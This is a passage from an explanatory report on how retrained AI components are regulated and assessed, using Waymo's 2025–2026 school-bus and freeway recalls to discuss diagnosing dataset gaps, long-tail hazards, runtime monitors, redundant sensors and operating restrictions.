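Once the rules apply, a provider must put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The assessment must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines this definition.

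A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by describing its planned retraining in the first one, much as an American manufacturer does in a change control plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. A plan to "retrain on new data as needed" would cover almost any change but would be too vague for an assessor to check much.

The Act has a separate exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes these as systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, and requires the provider to have determined the changes beforehand and had them assessed. Engineers who update a dataset choose the data and retrain the model themselves, so they would probably have to rely on having planned the change rather than on this exemption.

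Unplanned retraining is harder to judge. In one of CERRE's examples, a company retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of job applications. The new data is of the same kind, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. CERRE leaves open whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification. The definition of substantial modification doesn't distinguish between better and worse results, so an unplanned update that greatly improved detection in fog might also qualify.

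In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question. CERRE suggests including examples of changes that do and don't count, as European guidance on medical software already does, and perhaps performance thresholds where workable.

When a changed product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected, according to the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites. This rule avoids less retesting for a retrained neural network than for a machine that gets a new guard rail, because retraining can change the network's output for any image. The provider can reuse its documents on the camera or the instructions for users, but can't assume that earlier accuracy results still hold.

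Even a well-planned update can create a risk that assessing the updated system alone would miss. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that links several AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward for deterioration and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor retrains its model on data from newer patients, as its plan allows, and accuracy improves for elderly patients.

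Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the old version rated 200 of every 1,000 patients high-risk and the new one rates 150. The ward system now monitors 50 patients less closely, although nobody has changed it or tested it with the new ratings. The new ratings may be right, but the ward system's vendor chose its alarm thresholds for the old ones. CERRE doubts that testing each system separately can deal with such cases, and asks how the vendors should share responsibility.

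### Fast updates and renewed review

Under an FDA plan, or a plan that a provider includes in its first EU assessment, the assessor approves a series of changes in advance. The AI Act requires a new assessment for each substantial change that was not planned. In the United States, no federal agency approves a car's software before release, but the road-safety regulator can investigate afterwards, as in its query to Waymo about school buses, and seek a recall.

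The FDA supports planned updates because they let makers improve a device without waiting for a new review each time. Companies also have an interest in avoiding repeated assessments. CERRE, whose project had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, wants clearer limits so providers can tell in advance which updates need a new assessment. It also argues for similar definitions across EU laws so companies don't have to assess the same update twice under different criteria.

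EU legislators were cautious about unplanned changes because they may affect compliance. EASA insists that introducing AI must not lower safety expectations, and warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. Another reason for caution is the risk, analysed by Feng and colleagues, that useless updates pass by chance.

A hypothetical example illustrates the disagreement. A fleet's current detector makes ten dangerous errors a month. An update will probably reduce this to six but might raise it to 30. A review that always catches a bad update takes six months, during which the fleet keeps the old version.

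| Decision | Dangerous errors in six months |
|---|---|
| Wait for the review | 60 |
| Release now, and the update is good | 36 |
| Release now, and nobody notices for six months that it is bad | 180 |
| Release now, and roll back a bad update after one month | 80 |

If nobody would notice a bad update for six months, immediate release leads to fewer errors on average only if the chance of a bad update is below one in six. If the team would notice within a month, that threshold rises to about 55%. A company that wants to update without review therefore needs good monitoring as well as good test results. In a mammography program, missed cancers may take two years to be discovered, so monitoring can't work that quickly and the case for review before release is much stronger.

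## Why did Waymo's cars go on passing school buses after the software was updated?

No published investigation has established why Waymo's driverless taxis kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated their software in November 2025. Waymo traced earlier violations to faulty decision logic. In one later case, a remote worker answered a query from the car incorrectly, and in others the software may not have recognised the bus's signals. Training on more recordings of school buses could help the software recognise those signals, but it would do little to correct faulty logic or prevent human mistakes.

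An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign while children get on or off, and every state bans passing it then to protect the children from traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, told FOX 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses between 2014 and 2023.

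### The August release

In its defect notice to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the defect to software it released on 20 August 2025 and deployed broadly in mid-September. The software already had features to keep the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how it predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus might be obstructing it or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

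The feature for getting out of the way was old, and it became dangerous only when its input changed. A change to one component altered the behaviour of another, as in CERRE's hypothetical hospital.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected vehicles. The new version prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December without new software, because every affected car already had the November update.

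The defect may not account for all the violations before the update. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, dated between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district in Texas released videos of 19 violations that happened between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. At least seven of those 19 are therefore missing from Waymo's list. The missing ones may have had another cause, or Waymo may not have finished reviewing them when it filed the report.

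An incident in Atlanta points to a different cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's first investigation on 17 October, describes a car that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the driveway and the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. In the recall report, by contrast, the cars were already stopping for the bus.

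### Violations after the update

Some of the violations that critics counted against the update are weak evidence that it failed. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that the update was in place, and the district's lawyer replied on 20 November that five more violations had followed. But Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, and the last of the district's first 19 videos is from 14 November, so the cars in those five cases may still have been running the old software.

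Later violations are harder to explain away. The district had issued 20 citations by 5 December, according to The Washington Times (2025). Four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, brought the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin.

In January Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin's figures are consistent with this but far from proof of it. The district recorded 19 violations in the first 12 or 13 weeks of the school year and five in the next five and a half school weeks (assuming three weeks of holidays). The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.9. If the true rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance about one time in five.

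### Seven buses and four hours

In early December, the Austin school district offered Waymo buses and a parking lot for further tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said.

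Waymo could hardly have finished updating a dataset with the recordings within a week or two, so those violations don't show that the recordings were useless.

However, the session included only seven buses, and the district has 519. Two cars can record many frames in four hours, but all of these frames show the same seven buses. If a detector recognised the signals on all seven, and the seven were a random sample, it could still fail on up to 35% of buses under the zero-failure bound. A staged session also lacks most of what surrounds a real stop, such as oncoming traffic, parked cars and children crossing.

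Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". In February, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that the company was "incorporating those learnings into our systems", as quoted in CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*. That could mean new training data, new test cases, a changed rule or better instructions for remote workers. The public record does not show which component, if any, Waymo retrained on the Austin recordings, or that missing data caused any of the violations.

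### The wrong answer on 12 January

The best-documented violation happened at about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

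Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved. There was no crash.

The worker's wrong answer was clearly part of the cause, but so was the software's uncertainty, since a car that had recognised the signals would not have needed to ask. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't cover what the worker could see on the screen, how long the worker had to answer, or whether the passing traffic influenced the reply. A blurred picture or a badly designed display would need a different remedy from a lapse of attention.

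Waymo told Congress in February that its cars can reject suggestions from remote workers, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This safeguard did not prevent the violation on 12 January. That isn't surprising, because to reject the remote worker's reply, the software would have needed to answer the same question it had sent to the worker.

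### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. It wants to know whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

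Most of the violations came after the update, so it did not fix the problem completely. But the period after the update was much longer, so the update may still have reduced the rate of violations. Suppose a fleet commits ten violations a month for two months and then, after an update, five a month for five months. The monthly rate has halved, but 25 of the 45 violations come after the update. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many school buses the cars met in each period as well as how many they passed.

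Waymo replied to the query that it had received no school-bus citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. If it is correct, it is better evidence of progress than anything from the winter. At the winter rate of 0.9 a week, Waymo would have received about 18 citations in Austin alone over the roughly 20 school weeks from March to early November, so luck can't plausibly explain its receiving none.

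New training data may not have been responsible, since better logic, better-trained remote workers or routes that avoid school buses could produce the same result. Citations also undercount violations, since the first known case of the defect led to no citation. Austin catches violations with cameras on its buses, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching, as the safety researcher Phil Koopman points out.

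By mid-November, neither agency had announced a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put its release in 2027 or early 2028.

### Which failures could more bus recordings fix?

The best candidate explanation is that the software failed to recognise some buses' warning lights. Buses differ in their lights, and a strobing lamp is dark in some video frames, so a model trained mostly on other patterns might misread them. Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that its engineers considered this possibility. If the lights are visible in the car's recordings but the model classifies them with low confidence, more training examples from different buses, angles and times of day should help.

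The Atlanta case would be harder to fix this way. If the body of the bus blocked the car's view of its lights and stop sign, more recordings from the same position would not show them either. But the bus had also extended its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking too close to the bumper, and the car drove past it. With suitable examples, a model might learn to wait when that arm is out or when a school bus is standing across a driveway.

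More pictures of flashing lights would have done little to fix the defect in the recall report, because the cars had already slowed or stopped for the bus. Recordings of whole stops, from the first flash to the moment the bus pulls away, might have improved the predictions if the new method was a learned model. Waymo doesn't say in the report whether it was, or whether the August release involved new training data. The company changed the priorities instead, so a car should stay put even when the prediction is wrong.

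A dataset update can't correct a remote worker's mistake, though it can reduce how many questions workers have to answer. It could also make matters worse if a company uses workers' answers as labels without checking them, because the "No" answer from 12 January would then enter the training set as an example of a school bus with inactive signals.

### Waymo and its critics

After the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo defended its record by saying that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Peña told the Senate that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The company had refused the district's request to suspend service at school-run times.

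Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, reaches the opposite conclusion. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars commit school-bus violations at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he adds that "material improvement" is easier to achieve from such a poor starting point.

The two claims can't be compared without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter. Peña's "thousands" covers every city, while the best record of violations comes from one. Waymo received two dozen citations, whereas about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second, according to Austin's school police. This comparison has a similar weakness, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. It is still somewhat informative, because all of Waymo's cars run much the same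 software, so a correction after the first citation should have applied to all of them.

Koopman also counts two failed fixes, but these are the same software if Koopman means the November update and the December recall. Koopman's doubts about validation are better founded. Waymo often cites its safety record over more than 100 million miles. If the violations were new in autumn 2025, the cars had driven the earlier miles on different software, and those miles did not predict how the new release would behave around school buses. The recall report supports this objection, since Waymo states there that the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

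Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) describes three layers of review that every software update must pass, ending with a board that includes one of Waymo's chief executives. If Waymo had the same process in August 2025, the defective release passed all three layers.

Koopman's suggestion about the underlying cause is more speculative. Koopman would expect end-to-end machine learning, in which a system learns the whole path from sensor data to driving, to have trouble with rare situations that have their own rules. For example, a stop sign on a school bus means something different from one on a post. This would make the violations partly a data problem. However, Koopman doesn't claim that it explains them, and Waymo describes a separate feature for yielding to priority vehicles, which suggests that at least that behaviour was not learned end to end.

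### Telling a dataset gap from another cause

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator asked Waymo for much of the evidence that a diagnosis needs. For each incident, the list includes the exact software version, video from at least 30 seconds before the violation to 30 seconds after it, the car's planned path, its predictions for nearby road users and any exchange with a remote worker. NHTSA also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, and how often each car had met one. With such records, engineers can narrow down the cause in six steps:

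1. They find out which software the car was running. A violation on 10 November 2025 may involve a car that was still waiting for the update, so it can't count against the update.

2. They watch the recording from the car's own sensors. If a person can't tell from it that the signals are active, more recordings of the same kind won't teach a model to see them. The car may need a camera in a different place, or a rule to wait until it has a clear view.

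3. They compare the recording with the output of the perception component, the part that identifies objects. If it reported a school bus with active signals and the car drove on anyway, they look for the fault in the prediction, the planning or the remote help.

4. They replay the encounter in a simulator and correct one output at a time. Suppose the perception component missed the lights. If the simulated car stays put once engineers insert the right answer, the violation depended on that miss. If the car still drives on, there is a second fault, and better bus data alone would not have prevented the violation. Several corrections may each be enough. On 12 January, either a confident detection or a correct answer from the worker would probably have kept the car where it was.

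5. If perception was at fault, they count the training examples that resemble the missed case and check their labels. A dozen examples of a particular light pattern would suggest a gap. If there are thousands with correct labels, the problem is more likely to be the camera's resolution or the model.

6. They retrain with and without the new recordings. One group of models gets the additional bus recordings, and a control group gets the same amount of additional ordinary driving. Each group needs several models, because training is partly random. The engineers then test all of them on buses that supplied no training data. If only the models with the bus recordings improve, a dataset gap is the likely cause. If both groups improve equally, the model needed more data or training in general, and if neither does, the engineers should go back to the labels, the sensors and the model.

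## Which risks remain after the data has been corrected?

A retrained model can still make errors after the team has filled a real gap in the dataset and tests have confirmed that the model handles the missing condition. In the invented heavy-rain example, the update lowers the error rate from 1.38% to 1.08%, and most of the remaining errors are unrelated to rain. Some will come from conditions that nobody has listed, and others from changes in the world since the team made its recordings. Errors also occur when the sensors don't capture the information the model needs, and even in conditions that are well represented in the training data. Engineers can reduce these risks without better data, for example by restricting where the component operates, but those measures have their own weaknesses.

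### Hazards that nobody has met

Hazards may have a long tail, in which a few types occur often and a huge number of others, such as a sofa on a motorway or a horse in a tunnel, each occur very rarely. Each rare type adds almost nothing to the risk, but together they may account for much of it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls such settings "open worlds", where a system will encounter new objects, vehicles or diseases even within its operating domain.

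An invented fleet shows why fixing the hazards already seen may barely lower the total. Ten common types of hazard each cause one dangerous event per million kilometres. Another 10,000 rare types each cause one per billion kilometres. Each group therefore causes 100 events per 10 million kilometres. After every 10 million kilometres, the team fixes all the types it has seen, completely and without side effects:

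| Distance driven | Types fixed so far | Events per 10 million km still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 million km | about 110 | 99 |
| 20 million km | about 208 | 98 |
| 100 million km | about 960 | 90 |

The first round of fixes halves the total risk because it removes the common hazards. The second round takes nearly as much work but removes 1% of the remaining risk.

A team doesn't know how long its own tail is, but it can estimate this from its log of events. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

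chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

In the first 10 million kilometres, the invented fleet records about 200 events, and about 99 types appear exactly once. The estimated share of risk remaining is 99 ÷ 200, or about 50%, which matches the half that remains after the first round. If only four of the 200 events were the only one of their type, the estimate would be 2%, and fixing the known hazards would remove nearly all the risk.

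This works because, when one event is removed from the log, its type is missing from the rest only if that type occurred once. The share of such events therefore shows how often an event is of a type not found in a log only one event shorter.

The estimate assumes that events are independent and that the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions. It also depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. If they treat a boar at dusk and a boar at night as different hazards, more types appear only once and the estimate rises. The estimate doesn't account for severity, so even if the chance of a new type of event is only 2%, that event could be the worst accident the fleet ever has.

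### A domain that changes

A dataset that covered its domain last year may not cover it now, because cities redraw lanes, manufacturers sell new kinds of vehicle and hospitals replace their scanners.

Risk can rise even if no new kinds of cases appear, because models tend to do worse on rare cases and those cases can become more common. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at one that treats mainly veterans or people from rural areas. In the heavy-rain example, the updated detector is wrong in 5% of cases in heavy rain and 1% of other cases. If the share of driving in heavy rain rises from 2% to 10%, the total error rate rises from 1.08% to 1.40%, slightly above the rate before the update.

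When a new kind of vehicle appears, a team has to collect training and test data for it, retrain the perception component and often change the planning software too. A detector may label a delivery robot correctly while the planner has no rule for how much room to leave it. The fleet remains at risk until this work is finished. If four new kinds of object appear each year, each causes two dangerous errors a month, and the team takes three months to respond to each, the fleet makes 24 such errors a year even if every update is perfect. Responding twice as fast would halve that number.

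### Inputs that lack the necessary information

A low sun can overload part of a camera's sensor, so that all the pixels there reach their maximum value. That part of the image is then the same whether it covers a pedestrian or an empty road, and no model can tell which from that image alone.

Suppose 30 of every 1,000 images obscured by glare contain a pedestrian. The most a model can learn from these images is that the chance of a pedestrian is 3%. For every 1,000 images, it would raise 970 false alarms if it always reported a pedestrian and miss all 30 pedestrians if it never did. Another million glare images would make the 3% estimate more precise without lowering either error rate. But they could be used to train the model to recognise glare and report that the image is too obscured to check for pedestrians.

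Distance, darkness, fog, smoke and dust also make images ambiguous. A person who is 40 pixels tall at 50 metres is 10 pixels tall at 200 metres. The National Academies recommend that the system account for its uncertainty. If the camera can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should approach slowly until the picture is clearer.

Sometimes the information a component lacks was available a moment earlier. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over their response to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one car had followed a police officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer and there was a collision. Training on more pictures of officers would not have helped the car detect one who was hidden. A rule to keep obeying the last signal might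 have helped.

### Errors in familiar conditions

A model can also be wrong about a clear image of something it has seen thousands of times. The stop-sign recogniser that Sahu and Carlan tested missed 3.33% of signs before they added any snow. More data of the same kind helps less and less, as NVIDIA's driving experiments showed.

Wrong labels and false cues explain some of these errors. A more fundamental reason, according to the National Academies, is that safety depends on the model behaving smoothly between its training examples. For example, a model that recognises a cyclist at 20 and 30 metres should also recognise the same cyclist at 25 metres.

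Neural networks don't always behave this way. On RobustBench, a benchmark of images with small changes designed to fool a model, accuracy had not risen much above 70% when the National Academies wrote. Because an attacker picks those changes deliberately, the result greatly overstates how often a model will fail in ordinary use. But it shows that a familiar image can be very close to one the model gets wrong.

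### Can broad training cover unlisted conditions?

The long-tail calculation assumes that a model learns each hazard separately, which is probably too pessimistic. A model that has learned from many examples to avoid solid objects on the road may avoid a sofa without having seen one in training. People who favour larger and more varied datasets, or models pretrained on images and text from many sources, expect this kind of generalisation. If broader training let the invented fleet handle 80% of the hazards it had never met, the 99 remaining events would fall to about 20, whereas the second round of individual fixes removes only one event.

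Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this view. When Baniodeh and colleagues enlarged Waymo's models and datasets together, failures in simulated driving kept falling. Bogdoll and colleagues used general-purpose detectors that could find some pedestrians from roadside cameras when given only the name of the class, although none was reliable alone. Zhang and colleagues' program used a language model's general knowledge to propose most of the weaknesses that experts had identified, so broad training may also help engineers write the list of conditions.

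Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars have surely met many situations that nobody listed. But their record also depends on several sensors, maps, hand-written rules and remote workers, so we can't tell from it how much the training data contributed.

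In Naumann and colleagues' tests, adding data kept improving predictions after it had stopped improving simulated driving. Patel and Jung's threshold for clear weather let through almost twice the share of false detections in rain as in clear weather. Mao and colleagues found that broadly pretrained models can also lose some of their general knowledge when engineers train them further on driving data.

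None of these studies isolates conditions that were missing from every stage of training. This is hard to do because a model pretrained on web images has probably seen snow, even if a team removes all of it from the driving data. Engineers can get more direct evidence by counting, for each release, how many events per million kilometres are of types that nobody had trained for. That rate should fall if broad training works. A lower rate would show that the model handles unfamiliar hazards better on average, but not whether it can handle a particular one.

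### Restricting where the component operates

A component's risk comes only from the conditions in which it operates, so engineers can reduce that risk by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) while they prepare an update. Waymo did this in 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones on freeways.

Waymo had prepared for freeways at length. Before it offered the service to paying customers, its cars had carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year, and the company had tested them over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Waymo gives the following chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

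| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it identifies and responds to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it can find and address the causes |
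| 8 June | Its safety board decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | It begins to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation have the update |

Waymo continued its normal service on surface streets during the recall, according to the corrected version of ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Freeway rides seem to have returned later than the chronology suggests. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart on 29 July, but a day later Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, still expected cars back on Bay Area freeways within days. Waymo may have restarted without passengers or in other cities.

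Waymo kept its cars off entire freeways to avoid a few construction zones. A car can use its map to determine whether it is on a freeway, but to avoid only the construction zones it would have had to recognise them, which the cars had sometimes failed to do. A map can show planned closures in advance, but not closures that follow an accident.

The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help. A dataset update could have contributed to the better recognition, but Waymo doesn't say whether it retrained a model. It names two possible causes, failing to recognise the zone and choosing the wrong priorities. More images would help mainly with the first.

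The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes, and three more followed on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway.

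California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering all 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal reported on 23 November that the company was still working on a remedy. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

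It is hard to tell whether the June update helped. The first report lists 13 cases over 38 days in spring, and the new one lists 11 over 40 days in autumn. But Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring period, its fleet has since grown, and the first list leaves out some events. As with the school buses, a fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars passed in each period.

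The spring cases also show that the Good-Turing estimate depends heavily on how engineers count events. If they count each case as an event and sort the events into two types, missed closure signs and driving between cones, both types occurred several times and the estimate is zero. But the seven Bay Area cases happened on one day and may have involved the same closure. If engineers instead count each day as one event, there are three events, one of which is the only example of its type, and the estimate is one in three.

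Restrictions based on weather are harder to enforce than those based on a map. In May 2026, Waymo used weather limits and map updates while it prepared a remedy for a defect that could let its cars drive onto flooded roads, described in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The National Academies point out that a system using machine learning to check whether it is inside its permitted domain will sometimes get this wrong. For instance, fog may be too thin for the fog detector to register but thick enough to hide a pedestrian.

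### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor uses out-of-distribution detection to flag unfamiliar inputs to the rest of the system. Borg and colleagues built one into their simulated emergency-braking system. In artificial snow, the monitor that Sahu and Carlan tried cut the miss rate by about three-quarters on the images it accepted.

A monitor can miss a new object if the model represents it the same way as a familiar one. The National Academies call deep learning "lazy" because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. A network trained to tell cars from bicycles might learn little more than width and number of wheels. A horse-drawn carriage is wide and has four wheels, so the monitor could mistake it for a car and raise no alarm. Training on more varied data makes this less likely, but no dataset is sure to contain every way a new object could differ.

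The monitor's other weakness is false alarms. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of those but also 1% of ordinary images. In a million images, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are justified. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be dangerous, so slowing down slightly or waiting for several alarms in a row is more suitable.

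### A second, independent channel

Radar may detect a boar that the camera misses. In Werling and colleagues' illustrative example, three sensors combined failed about a hundred times less often than the best single sensor.

The benefit depends on how often the channels fail together. Suppose that either of two channels is enough to make the car brake, each fails with probability p, and a share β of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other. Then:

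probability that both fail ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If each channel fails with probability p = 0.1% per encounter and the channels are fully independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, both fail in about one encounter in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Reducing either channel's other failures would then barely lower the rate at which both fail.

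Two networks trained on the same recordings can fail together in conditions the recordings lack, even if their designs differ. A second detection channel gives better protection if it works differently, as radar does by measuring an echo instead of recognising an animal. Combining channels also involves a choice between errors. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both.

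### Safe fallbacks and human supervision

A fallback is a simpler behaviour, such as slowing down or pulling over, that the system uses when it can't be sure. Lower speed helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, and ignoring reaction time, a car needs about 77 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only 19 metres from 50 km/h. If the car recognises an obstacle 60 metres ahead, it hits the obstacle at about 47 km/h when braking from 100 km/h, but stops about 41 metres short of it when braking from 50 km/h.

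A system that correctly detects a hazard must still choose a safe response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect in Waymo's flood recall was that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. More pictures of floods would not have corrected this response, because the car had already detected the flood. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind.

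Human supervisors can recognise things that no dataset contained. A driver behind the wheel can act at once, and Potter reports that Waymo has continued to test on freeways with trained specialists in the driver's seat. A remote worker usually helps only when the software requests it. If the software requests help with one school bus in 100 and workers answer 2% of those requests wrongly, they cause a mistake at one bus in 5,000. The wrong answer in Austin on 12 January shows that workers do make such mistakes, but one case isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Remote workers also can't help with buses that the software misjudges with high confidence, because it doesn't request help with those.

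### Deciding what to do while an update is pending

In the ISO 21448 process that Borg and colleagues describe, engineers have to modify the function if its response to a triggering condition leaves an unacceptable risk. Collecting data makes sense only if the sensor recordings contain the information the model needs. If glare has made a pedestrian invisible in the recordings, the team should start with another sensor or a restriction on the function.

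When data would help, the team still has to decide what the fleet should do during the months the update takes. In the heavy-rain example, keeping the cars parked in heavy rain takes effect immediately, reduces service by 2% and avoids 29% of the errors. Even if the cars fail to detect a tenth of the heavy rain and keep driving, the error rate for the remaining driving is about 1.04%, slightly lower than the 1.08% after the update.

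However, people who can't get a driverless taxi in heavy rain may drive themselves. If a share s of the cancelled trips goes to human drivers, the restriction lowers the total harm only when:

risk per trip with the component > s × risk per trip with a human driver

Suppose 60% of the cancelled trips go to human drivers. Restricting the component in heavy rain then improves safety if it is more than 0.6 times as dangerous as a human driver in those conditions. Waymo could cite its low crash rate to argue against broad restrictions, but it would need the rate for the restricted condition, because an average over all driving is weak evidence about safety in, for example, construction zones.

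An immediate restriction is most justified when a hazard is severe and has a clear boundary, such as a type of road. If the car can't recognise the boundary, the team has to restrict something broader, as Waymo did with freeways. For a rare and mild hazard, slowing down and monitoring may be enough.

The team also has to decide when to lift the restriction. California's regulator wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and Potter reports that it has given no timetable. Ordinary driving would provide that proof slowly. The 13 spring cases occurred on three of 38 days. If that was the normal rate, the whole fleet would have to drive on freeways for about 37 days without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. With 100 supervised test cars instead of 3,871, this would take almost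 four years.

Testing on closures alone is much faster. If the cars handle 59 independent closures without a mistake, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than 5% of closures of that kind. The training data must not include any of the 59, and the set must be as varied as the closures on real freeways. Staged closures with neatly placed cones would leave out accidents, missing signs and police officers who wave traffic through.
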